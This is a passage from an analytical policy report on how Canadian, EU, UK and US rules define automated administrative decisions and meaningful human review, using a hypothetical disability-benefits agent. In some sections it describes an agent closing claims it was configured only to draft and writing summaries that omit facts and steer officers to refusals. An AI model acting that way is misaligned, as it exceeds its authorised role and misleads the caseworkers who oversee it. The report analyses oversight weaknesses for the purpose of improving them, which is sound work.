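Canada's directive covers administrative decisions, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text defines such a decision as one that an authorised official makes under an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative (powers the government holds without a statute, such as issuing passports) and that "affects legal rights, privileges or interests". The redraft that the Government of Canada circulated in November 2024 kept this wording. The definition excludes a minister's choice of office furniture, which affects nobody's rights, and a private landlord's refusal of a tenant, which involves no public power.

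The reference to an authorised official is most sensibly read as meaning the official's legal power, whoever or whatever exercises it, though the wording looks awkward for software that issues refusals by itself. The directive lets software issue decisions without direct human involvement at the two lower impact levels, and that permission would be pointless if only a human's decision could be administrative.

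The Government of Canada's scope guide gives a shorter and slightly wider definition, which covers any decision with "the potential to affect" those rights. Its examples include assessing applications for permits and benefits, appointing someone to a public service job, and launching an investigation into a person's conduct. So the department may already be making an administrative decision about the woman when it sends her claim to a fraud investigator, even if the investigator clears her the next day.

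Article 22 of the GDPR covers public and private bodies alike, including ministries, banks and employers, as long as the decision has "legal effects" on a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation does not define "decision". Lawyers from Covington explain in Privacy Laws & Business (2025) that legal effects typically arise when a decision changes someone's legal status, entitlements or contractual rights. The GDPR's preamble lists automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. The UK kept this test when it replaced the article through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which defines a "significant decision" as one with a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

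Data protection law protects only individuals, but Canada's directive also counts businesses as clients. A company that loses a food permit because of a software error therefore has the directive's safeguards in Canada but no claim under Article 22 in the EU.

The American memorandum is broader and covers "decisions or actions". OMB requires that they have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The longer definition, as quoted in OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, starts with the civil rights of "an individual or entity". Because the memorandum includes actions, no one has to make a ruling for it to apply. A customs officer who searches a traveller's bag because software flagged it has taken an action that affects the traveller's rights, whether or not anyone would call the search a decision.

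The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) starts from a "decision-making process with public effect", meaning one that affects members of the public, whatever their nationality and wherever they live. Officials should consider whether the process materially affects people or organisations, has a legal or economic impact, affects their rights, or influences whether they get onto a programme. The policy sets a low bar by also counting tools that directly process what people have submitted, such as an application or a complaint.

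Two examples in the 2024 policy show how low the threshold for being in scope is. A tool that turns handwriting into text is out of scope in an archive. The same tool is in scope when it digitises paper application forms, because if it reads some people's handwriting badly, their applications may fail more often. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), first published in January 2023, referred to "direct or indirect" public effect. The 2024 policy dropped those words, although the effect in its handwriting example is very indirect.

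The standard also requires a record for any tool that interacts directly with the general public, even if the tool plays no part in a decision and affects nobody's entitlement. It therefore covers a chatbot that points visitors to the right page of a government website, but not an identical chatbot for the department's own IT support.

### Canada's "related assessment"

Until April 2023, Canada's directive applied to systems used to "recommend or make" an administrative decision about a client. Departments had trouble with the phrase. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), a set of consultation slides, explained that the line between recommending and making a decision was unclear and that readers could take "recommend" as a high threshold. For example, a department could have argued that its fraud-scoring tool was exempt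 because a score of 18% is not a recommendation.

Officials proposed replacing "recommend or make" with "support". They said this would not change the scope, because the directive's definition of an automated decision system already included technology that assists judgement.

The final text did not use "support". AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* dates the amendment to 25 April 2023. Since then, the directive has applied to systems used "to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". The assurance about unchanged scope concerned the draft wording and does not straightforwardly apply to the final version. "Related assessment" is wider than "recommend", since a system can assess a person by scoring them without recommending anything. But it is arguably narrower than "support", because software that only fetches an applicant's records supports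 the decision without assessing anyone.

The amendment brought scoring tools into scope for departments that had relied on the word "recommend" to exclude them, but it probably changed little for departments that had read the whole directive broadly.

Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 redraft defines "related assessment", but the Government of Canada's scope guide interprets the term broadly. Under the guide, a system is in scope if it makes or supports decisions "at any point in the decision-making process". A decision counts as partly automated when software gives an officer information, produces an analysis that influences the officer, or makes one of a series of decisions leading to the final one. The guide in effect restores the idea of support that the drafters left out of the directive. A department that wanted a narrower scope could still rely on the directive's wording, which a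 guide cannot amend, but it would have to explain why it was ignoring the government's published interpretation.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

EU law has no phrase like "related assessment", and the EU's courts had to determine whether a step before the final decision can itself count as a decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the SCHUFA case was the first in which the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR.

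SCHUFA calculates the probability that a consumer will behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. It places the person in a group with comparable characteristics and predicts similar behaviour, much as the fraud model does with old claims. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

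OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, when it rests solely on automated processing, and when it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court found all of these in the score:

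- **Decision.** The GDPR leaves the word undefined, but its preamble mentions that a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded that the concept is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **Solely automated.** Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden described an automated calculation.
- **Effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the consumer significantly, at the very least.

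The court then considered what would happen if it treated the score as a preparatory act and only the bank's refusal as a decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, since it would not have made one. The bank might owe her an explanation but generally could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court described this gap in her protection as a risk of circumventing Article 22.

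This second argument is probably the stronger of the two. Oddly, under the argument from wording, the court attributed the effect of the refusal to the score, even though it was the bank that refused. Whether a score is a decision therefore depends on how someone else uses it. If another lender treated the same score as one of ten factors, it would not have a determining role, and producing it would presumably not be a decision for that lender. SCHUFA might not know how each of its customers uses the score.

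A benefits department faces the same uncertainty, because the court did not say what percentage counts as "almost all". Suppose the fraud model flags 1,000 claims in a year. If the department refuses 960 of them, the score looks as decisive as SCHUFA's. If investigators clear 700, the score's main effect on most of the people flagged is delay, and the question is whether that delay is significant.

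It is also unclear how far the judgment applies when one department both calculates the score and uses it. An in-house score that officials almost always follow is probably a decision too, because the court based its broad reading of "decision" on the wording of the GDPR, which does not depend on how many organisations are involved. However, the gap the court worried about arises only between two organisations, since a claimant dealing with a single department can ask it for all the information.

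If producing the score is an automated decision, it is prohibited unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes it necessary, or legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards. Public bodies will mostly have to rely on legislation. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision on scoring because the provision regulated the use of a probability value and not its creation. A benefits law that only allows officials to consult a risk score could have the same defect.

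The person also gains a right to an explanation. The February 2025 ruling on trade secrets concerned the same pattern, in which a mobile phone operator refused a contract after another company's automated credit assessment. According to the Covington lawyers in Privacy Laws & Business, the company must explain the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used, and sending a complex formula is not enough.

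Canada reaches the same result more easily, because a fraud score is an assessment about a client and nobody has to show that officers usually follow it. The American phrase "principal basis" is closer to the court's "determining role", so agencies must also find out how much weight officials actually give a score.

### Six things an agent might do

Unlike a model that produces a single score for someone to examine, an agent working on the disability claim produces many outputs, most of them minor, including actions as well as assessments. The table shows how the decision criterion alone applies to some common outputs, assuming that the agent passes the technology test and that no caseworker checks the step. The results are interpretations of the texts, and officials could reasonably dispute several of them.

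| What the agent does | Canada's directive | EU and UK data protection law | US high-impact category | UK transparency standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directs a visitor to a web page | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Tells a visitor she does not qualify | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | In |
| Asks for a newer medical report | Out if the law fixes the requirement; in if the agent judges the report | Usually out | Usually out | Probably in |
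| Reorders the queue of claims | In, unless legislation sets the order | Depends on the delay | Depends on the delay | In if the order could affect decisions |
| Summarises a file for an eligibility officer | In | Usually out | In only if the officer relies mainly on it | In |
| Closes a claim nobody has decided | Probably in | Probably in | Probably in | In |

### Answering questions

Canada's scope guide includes chatbots that advise officers but excludes those that direct clients to websites. It does not address chatbots that answer clients' questions themselves.

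New York City's MyCity chatbot was of that kind. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that it was telling people they could do things that are illegal. It said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and that shops and restaurants could refuse cash, although the city has required most of them to accept it since 2020. It also said that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, but refusing them is illegal discrimination in New York. Ten Markup staff members each asked the chatbot about vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer.

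The city left the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings that answers might be wrong. Almost two years later, in January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that the city would shut it down to save money.

None of the four jurisdictions' rules governs a New York City agency, but the city's chatbot is a useful test of their wording. The city had not decided anything about anyone. A landlord who believed the chatbot's answer would turn away a tenant, who would have no way of knowing that a government chatbot had played a part. Canada's definition would exclude this case because the landlord's refusal is not an administrative decision. Article 22 would not help the tenant either, since the chatbot held no data about them. The American test would apply only if an agency treated a landlord's private act as one of the "decisions or actions" that make AI high-impact, which would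 be a strained reading.

Only the UK's standard clearly covers such a chatbot, and it would require no more than a published record. The record might have told the public who was responsible for the chatbot's answers, but it would not have corrected them.

The problem is not confined to New York. Canada's Auditor General reported in October 2025 that the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot had answered two of six test questions correctly. (The agency is exempt from the directive in any case.)

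The harder case is a chatbot that assesses the person it is talking to. Suppose the woman with the back injury types in a household income of 1,950, and the chatbot replies that she will not qualify without the conversation ever covering the one-off insurance payment that inflated the figure. She never applies. The UK policy clearly covers this, since one of its examples is an assistant that suggests services people may be eligible for after they explain their circumstances. In Canada, she could point out that the list of in-scope activities includes "generating an assessment, score or classification about the client". The department would answer that the assessment has to relate to an administrative decision, and that it makes no such decision until someone applies.

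The department is probably right on the wording. But the result is uncomfortable, because a letter wrongly refusing her claim would have included notice that she could appeal, and the chatbot's reply ended the claim without a letter.

### Requests, queues and summaries

Whether an agent's request for a document falls within Canada's directive can depend on why the agent makes it. If the programme's regulation requires a medical report from the past year, an agent that compares two dates and asks for a new report is doing little more than the clerical checks that Canada's scope guide excludes. But if the agent reads the report, concludes that it does not show whether the applicant can work, and asks for another, the request falls within the directive, because the guide's examples of administrative decisions include assessing "information in support of" applications.

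Under data protection law, whether something counts as a decision depends more on its consequences than on the reasoning behind it. A letter that asks a claimant for a doctor's report and leaves the claim open has little effect. But if the department closes claims after 30 days without a reply, and the claimant's doctor has a six-week waiting list, the same letter practically decides the claim.

Reordering a queue also refuses nobody. Suppose 6,000 claims are waiting, half of them simple and half complex. The department handles 200 a day, and each day 150 simple and 50 complex ones arrive. If staff take claims in order of arrival, the woman, whose claim is complex, waits 30 days. If an agent moves the simple claims to the front, staff spend the first 60 days clearing the 3,000 simple claims in the backlog and the new ones that arrive. After that, they can handle 50 complex claims a day, and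 with 3,000 of those ahead of her, she waits another 60 days. Her wait has grown from 30 days to 120, and she will probably never learn why.

Canada's guide covers software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria it worked out itself, as a language model usually would. It excludes sorting by criteria set in legislation and forwarding emails to an inbox because they contain certain keywords. Under the UK policy, a tool that scores the complexity of a case and assigns a caseworker accordingly needs a record if a case-by-case assessment finds that this could affect decisions. In the EU, 90 extra days without income is arguably a similarly significant effect for someone with no savings, but an extra week probably is not.

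Assigning a court case to a judge can raise legal questions even when the assignment has nothing to do with the merits of the case. A Polish court has asked the Court of Justice whether judges can count as independent when software assigns their cases at random and outsiders cannot check how it works. The case concerns the right to a fair trial, not Article 22. The referring court also complained of uneven workloads and delay, according to Privacy Laws & Business, which listed the case as pending in October 2025.

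Whether the rules cover a summary depends largely on whether officials use it to make a decision. Canada's rules cover a summary of client information that officers use to determine eligibility, but not an AI summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues. Similarly, the UK government requires a published record for a tool that summarises public submissions for officials who will base a decision on the summary, but not for a civil servant's use of an AI assistant to summarise a meeting.

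Data protection law is harder to apply here, because the reasoning in SCHUFA fits a score better than a summary. A low score suggests a refusal, and someone can count how often refusals follow, whereas a neutral summary doesn't suggest any outcome. But summaries are rarely quite neutral. If the agent writes "household income 1,950, above the limit" and omits the insurance payment, an officer who reads only the summary will refuse the claim, while one who opens the file might not. OMB tells agencies to evaluate the AI's "specific output" when they apply the high-impact definition. Under that approach, a summary that an officer relies on almost entirely could be the principal basis for the refusal, even though the software never recommended one.

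### Whether closing a ticket is a decision

The hardest action to classify is one that ends a case without deciding it. In the Government of Canada's guide on agents, a service agent does this by accident when it closes tickets instead of only drafting replies. In the version of the story where the department has prepared properly, the agent cannot send replies or change a ticket's status. If it tries to close a ticket, it is paused and staff are alerted, and they can reopen the tickets in one step. The guide presents this as a lesson in safe design and does not discuss whether closing a ticket is a decision.

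In many cases, closing a ticket is clearly not a decision. If someone asked when the office opens and got a reply, closing the ticket affects none of their rights. Closing a benefit claim is different, because the claimant is entitled to an answer and will not get one.

One could reasonably argue that even this closure is a malfunction, like a lost letter, and not an administrative decision. Nobody exercised a legal power or weighed her case. The directive applies to systems "used to" make decisions or assessments, and officials configured this agent for drafting, so on paper it was never used that way.

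The argument works for a single accident but weakens as closures continue. Once managers know that the agent closes claims and leave it running, they are using it to close claims. The scope guide's summary refers to decisions that have the potential to affect rights, which also favours looking at what the system does to people. Canadian courts can already order an official to decide a matter that the official has unlawfully left undecided, so the law does not treat inaction on a claim as neutral.

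The definitions based on effects handle this better. Under the GDPR, a closure that stops a disability payment is easily a "measure" with a significant effect, and its degree of automation is hardly in dispute because no human was involved. The American text covers "actions", so it doesn't matter whether anyone made a decision. The UK policy refers to an impact on the "receipt of, or denial of a programme", and a person whose claim is closed receives nothing. Canada's definition is tied to an official using a legal power, which made sense when software either produced a ruling or helped someone produce one, but an agent can change a person's position without doing either.

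If the department does not regard the closure of the woman's claim as a decision, it will not send her the explanation that Canada's directive requires for refusals at the higher impact levels, or tell her how to challenge the result. She will have no refusal to appeal, and she may keep waiting for an answer to a claim the system lists as resolved.

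## How much of the decision must be automated

Once a department accepts that refusing the woman's disability claim is a decision, it must still work out how much of that decision the agent made. The caseworker might never have seen the claim, might have pressed a button to confirm the agent's refusal, or might have read the whole file and used the agent only to find a page. Most of the rules exempt the department from their requirements if a person does enough of the work, but they differ on how much is enough.

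### Five tests, from narrow to broad

Article 22 of the GDPR has the narrowest test, since it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a token human review does not take a decision outside the article. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

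A dispute between Uber and several drivers showed that it can be hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer meets that standard. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud, and the company closed their accounts. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted that a team of Uber employees had reviewed each case. But in April 2023 the appeal court found that human involvement in some of the same closures was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what the employees knew or were qualified to judge.

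The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the authorities' idea into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The threshold is roughly the same as the EU's, but the Secretary of State can change it without a new Act by making regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not. UK courts also do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which extended the EU test to a score that another organisation's staff almost always act on.

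Under the American test, set out in OMB's 2025 memorandum, AI can be high-impact even when a person makes or oversees the decision, as long as the AI's output was the "principal basis" for it. A caseworker's signature therefore doesn't settle whether the AI is high-impact, and the agency has to look at what the caseworker relied on. The memorandum gives no method for weighing the different grounds for a decision against each other.

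The UK's transparency standard requires only "significant influence" on the decision-making process, so it covers a fraud score that counts as one of five serious factors. Canada's definition has no threshold. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces" an official's judgement, however small its contribution.

The table applies these tests to the same agent. In every row but the last, the agent reads the woman's 60-page file and writes a half-page summary with a proposed outcome, and only the caseworker's role changes. In the last row, the agent only fetches documents. The entries are interpretations of the texts.

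| What the caseworker does | GDPR Article 22 | UK data protection law | US high-impact category | UK transparency standard | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent sends the refusal | In | In | In | In | In |
| Confirms 40 drafted refusals in ten minutes | Probably in | Probably in | In | In | In |
| Reads the summary, and opens the file only if something looks odd | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably in | In | In |
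| Reads the file, reaches a view, then compares it with the summary | Out | Out | Probably out | In if the summary could change the result | In |
| Reads the file and uses the agent only to fetch documents | Out | Out | Out | Probably out | Doubtful |

The cases in the second and third rows can produce identical records, with the same caseworker's name beside the same refusal. Only the timestamps and a log of whether anyone opened the file would distinguish them.

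A department's agent can also move from one row to another without any change to the software. If half the staff are off sick in January, caseworkers who used to read files will start reading summaries instead, and a system that was outside Article 22 in December may come within it without anyone having decided that it should.

### The American test in 2024 and 2025

OMB used the phrase "principal basis" before the current memorandum, in M-24-10, issued in March 2024 under President Biden. M-24-10 had two risk categories, and a system could belong to both. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a particular person or organisation that significantly affected, for example, civil rights or access to government services. The "safety-impacting" category covered risks to life, the environment, critical infrastructure and similar interests, and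 included AI whose output produced an action directly.

For both categories, agencies had to test the AI, assess its impact, monitor it and train staff. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to check for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and merged its "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into a single "high-impact" one. Agencies no longer had to offer an opt-out or individual notice, but they still had to provide human review and appeal. The degree of automation that triggers these duties barely changed, so AI agent output that counted as the principal basis for refusing a claim in 2024 would still count under the new memo.

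Both memoranda list uses that agencies must presume to be covered. Both lists include determining eligibility for benefits and detecting fraud in government services, which would cover the department's fraud model. In 2024 the presumption applied to AI that could "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. This is a lower threshold than "principal basis", so the presumption covered more systems, but an agency could then argue that a particular system should not be covered.

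Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer decided whether a presumed use met the definition, based on a documented risk assessment of that system in its context. Under M-25-21, other officials can decide this and send their reasons to the chief AI officer. The people running a programme, who have the most to gain from avoiding the duties, now have more say in whether those duties apply.

In the third row of the table, such an official would argue that the caseworker's judgement was the principal basis for the decision and the summary only an aid. That would be hard to defend if a log showed that caseworkers open one file in twenty, but the memorandum does not require anyone to produce the log.

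OMB has not changed this wording in 2026, but agencies now have more reason to find that a use does not qualify as high-impact, because the one-year deadline for applying the safeguards to existing high-impact uses passed on 3 April. The personnel agency's August advice on hiring tools also favors such a finding.

### The AI Act's filter for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, with no test like "solely" or "principal" for how much of a decision is automated. An AI system intended for a listed purpose, such as evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, is high-risk by default. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for comment in May, state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it cannot change what a system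 is for. The Act instead makes human oversight one of the duties that a high-risk system must meet. Under the AI Act, the department therefore has to provide the kind of reviewer who would take the agent outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls a filter, lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The provider is whoever develops the system or has it developed under its own name. The Commission wants providers to read all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Human involvement can matter, but only as evidence that the task is minor.

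- **A narrow procedural task.** The system might convert scans to text, file documents in fixed folders or mark exact duplicates. Flagging incomplete forms so that staff can return them could also qualify. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or giving them a score, probably would not.
- **Improving work a human has finished.** A system may flag contradictions in a completed decision or make its wording clearer, provided it does not change anyone's legal or economic position.
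- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A system may compare completed eligibility checks with earlier ones and report the discrepancies for a proper human review. It may not propose outcomes on live cases.
- **Preparing for an assessment.** A system may give a caseworker the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance. A recommendation on the particular case is no longer preparation, because the Commission considers that it "plays a decisive role".

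An agent that returned the woman's form because she forgot to attach a medical report would probably pass the filter. If it read the report and concluded that it did not show she was unable to work, it would fail. The half-page summary is less clear, but choosing which facts from 60 pages the caseworker sees looks a lot like sorting documents into useful and less useful. The summary is also about her case, while the Commission's example of a preparatory output is general legal information. On this reading, the summary is high-risk even if it doesn't propose an outcome.

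A system cannot use the filter if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation or likely behaviour. The fraud model profiles people, so it is high-risk if the department uses its score to help decide eligibility, however small a part the score plays. The European Commission says that sorting people by age or sex alone is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement. An agent that extracts a date of birth can therefore still use the filter, but one that estimates whether a back injury will keep someone from working cannot. The provider cannot avoid this by splitting the agent into small exempt parts, because linked systems are assessed together under the draft.

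The Commission's draft is stricter than the SCHUFA judgment in one respect, because it treats any case-specific recommendation as decisive even without evidence of how often caseworkers follow it. This avoids disputes about override rates, but it also makes a recommendation that caseworkers routinely ignore as high-risk as one they always accept.

The weak point is that the provider assesses its own system, based on its intended purpose. Before launch, the provider must write down which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone, and must register the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties. But if a system is classified as preparatory and overworked caseworkers then copy its output into refusals, the classification was still correct when the provider made it.

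### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The EU is also revising the GDPR through a package of amendments to its digital laws known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would replace the individual's "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are permitted only on the existing grounds of contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent.

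The Commission's proposal would also settle a dispute about the contract exception. If a bank could easily have an employee assess a loan, one can argue that automating the assessment isn't "necessary" for the contract and that the exception doesn't apply. Under the proposal, the exception would be available whether or not a human could have taken the decision.

The member states have changed position during negotiations in the Council. A first compromise draft in March 2026 appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, which welcomed the change. By May, the draft again rewrote the article, but with the old "right not to be subject" wording. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) reads this as keeping the prohibition in principle that the Court of Justice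 recognised in SCHUFA, and regrets that the clarification on contracts moved to the preamble, where it is not binding. The same draft asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, to specify the criteria for Article 22 decisions based on profiling.

The Council of the EU's June draft negotiating mandate (2026) kept the clarification in the preamble and added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The member states announced an agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

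Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026) expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). It may take longer. The Austrian privacy group noyb counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the data protection and cookie provisions (*Ranking*), and Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, described a pause in the talks after a split in Parliament's largest party group (*Digital Omnibus*). For now, the 2018 text applies unchanged.

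The outcome matters little to a benefits department. The dispute over contracts hardly affects an authority that relies on legislation to automate its decisions. More importantly, both the Commission's proposal and the Council's drafts keep the word "solely". They would change when an organisation may take a solely automated decision and how firmly the law discourages it, but they would not make it easier to tell whether a decision is solely automated when the caseworker reads only the summary.

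### What reviewers do with advice

Some rules stop applying when a human is involved in the decision, on the assumption that the reviewer exercises judgement. The caseworker may know that a one-off insurance payment is not income, or notice that a doctor's letter contradicts the summary. Unlike the agent, the caseworker can also answer questions from a supervisor or a court. If reviewers work like this, claimants already have much of the protection the rules would provide. If reviewers mostly accept what the software proposes, the exemption removes protection from claimants whose cases the software in effect decides.

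From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015).

A rate of changes as low as 0.58% suggests rubber-stamping but does not prove it. If the software is wrong about 5 people in 1,000, perfect reviewers will change 0.5% of its results. If it is wrong about 50 in 1,000, a rate of 0.58% means that the reviewers missed nearly all the errors. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which results were wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant errors for the reviewers to find.

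Several recent experiments have done this with language models. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of their three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than working alone when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, even though participants were free to work out the answer themselves.

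Expertise and training do not remove the effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with access to a language model's recommendations. Doctors who saw sound recommendations scored about 85%, while those who saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%. The trial was small and used only written cases, but these doctors were better prepared than most caseworkers are likely to be.

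*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), an older study, suggests that experience helps people somewhat in resisting bad advice. In the study, 27 radiologists graded breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the scans right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

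Patterns of error seem harder to notice than single errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Someone who sees one applicant at a time can hardly notice that a system treats women worse on average.

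*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. So officials may not defer to machines more than to people, but a caseworker who trusts an agent as much as an experienced colleague will still rarely check its work.

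### When review works

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a risk score from a predictive model. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The workers did not know about the fault, and the pattern held even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

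These workers had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records, so they had evidence besides the score. The radiologists also had the scan, so such evidence alone is not enough. But a caseworker who sees only the agent's summary has nothing to check it against.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, fits this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The combination did better where the humans alone outperformed the AI. Human review therefore adds most where the reviewer has relevant knowledge that the software lacks, and as models improve, fewer reviewers will have such knowledge on routine cases.

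On 23 July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority issued guidance on meaningful human intervention for any organisation that uses algorithms for decisions covered by Article 22. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, and must understand AI well enough to do so. The interface must present information in context and avoid encouraging assessors to accept the result. Assessors also need enough time, a manageable workload and real authority to override the result. The organisation must document its policy, train its staff and monitor measures such as the override rate.

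People with the authority to reject a system's output may seldom use it if disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Government software can also make disagreeing harder. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that Home Office staff using a tool that recommends immigration enforcement action had to explain why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one.

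Of all the conditions, giving reviewers enough time costs the most. Suppose the department decides 200 disability claims a day, and a caseworker needs 25 minutes to read a file but 3 minutes to read a summary. Reading every file would take about 83 hours a day, the work of 11 full-time caseworkers, while reading every summary would take 10 hours. The department presumably bought the agent to save that time, and review of the kind the Dutch regulator describes would use up much of the saving. The department could instead reserve full review for proposed refusals, where a mistake hurts the claimant most, and accept that some people will get money in error.

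Overrides are also a poor measure unless the department knows how often the agent is wrong. The department could add old claims with known errors to the queue and count how many the caseworkers catch. This would give it evidence of whether its reviewers are a meaningful part of the decision, which few departments now have. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do the oversight that governments assign to them. It makes a similar proposal, that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

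### When an agent asks for many small approvals

In each of the experiments above, a person received one piece of advice on one case. An agent may instead ask permission to query the tax database, then to request a document, then to mark the medical evidence as complete, and finally to send a letter. Each request is small and most are harmless.

Software developers already approve or reject actions proposed by AI agents. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests presumably deserved approval, but the company still cited the tedium of approving them as a reason to let software screen most of the steps.

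Experienced users of AI agents seem to supervise by watching for trouble instead of checking every step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Developers can supervise this way because they usually notice broken code within minutes, whereas a wrongly refused claim may only be discovered if the claimant appeals.

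Suppose a caseworker handles 30 claims a day and an agent asks for eight approvals on each. That makes 240 requests, and a caseworker with 80 minutes to review them has 20 seconds for each. If the caseworker had to check only the day's eight proposed refusals, the same 80 minutes would allow ten minutes for each, enough to open the file and find the insurance payment.

Approving an agent's work in small steps also keeps the caseworker from seeing some important choices. The caseworker sees only the steps that need permission, and the agent can leave a fact out of a summary without permission. By the time the agent requests approval to send the letter, the letter is consistent with everything the caseworker has already approved, so rejecting it means doubting their own earlier decisions as well as the agent's work.

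In law, the approvals make the agent look less automated than it is. If none of them concerned whether the woman qualifies, no person took that decision, and the refusal should count as solely automated under both the EU and UK tests, even if the department produces a log of eight human clicks on her claim. The American test is difficult to apply for a different reason. Agencies must identify the output that served as the principal basis for the decision, but an agent may have built up the ground for refusal over several steps that the caseworker approved one by one.

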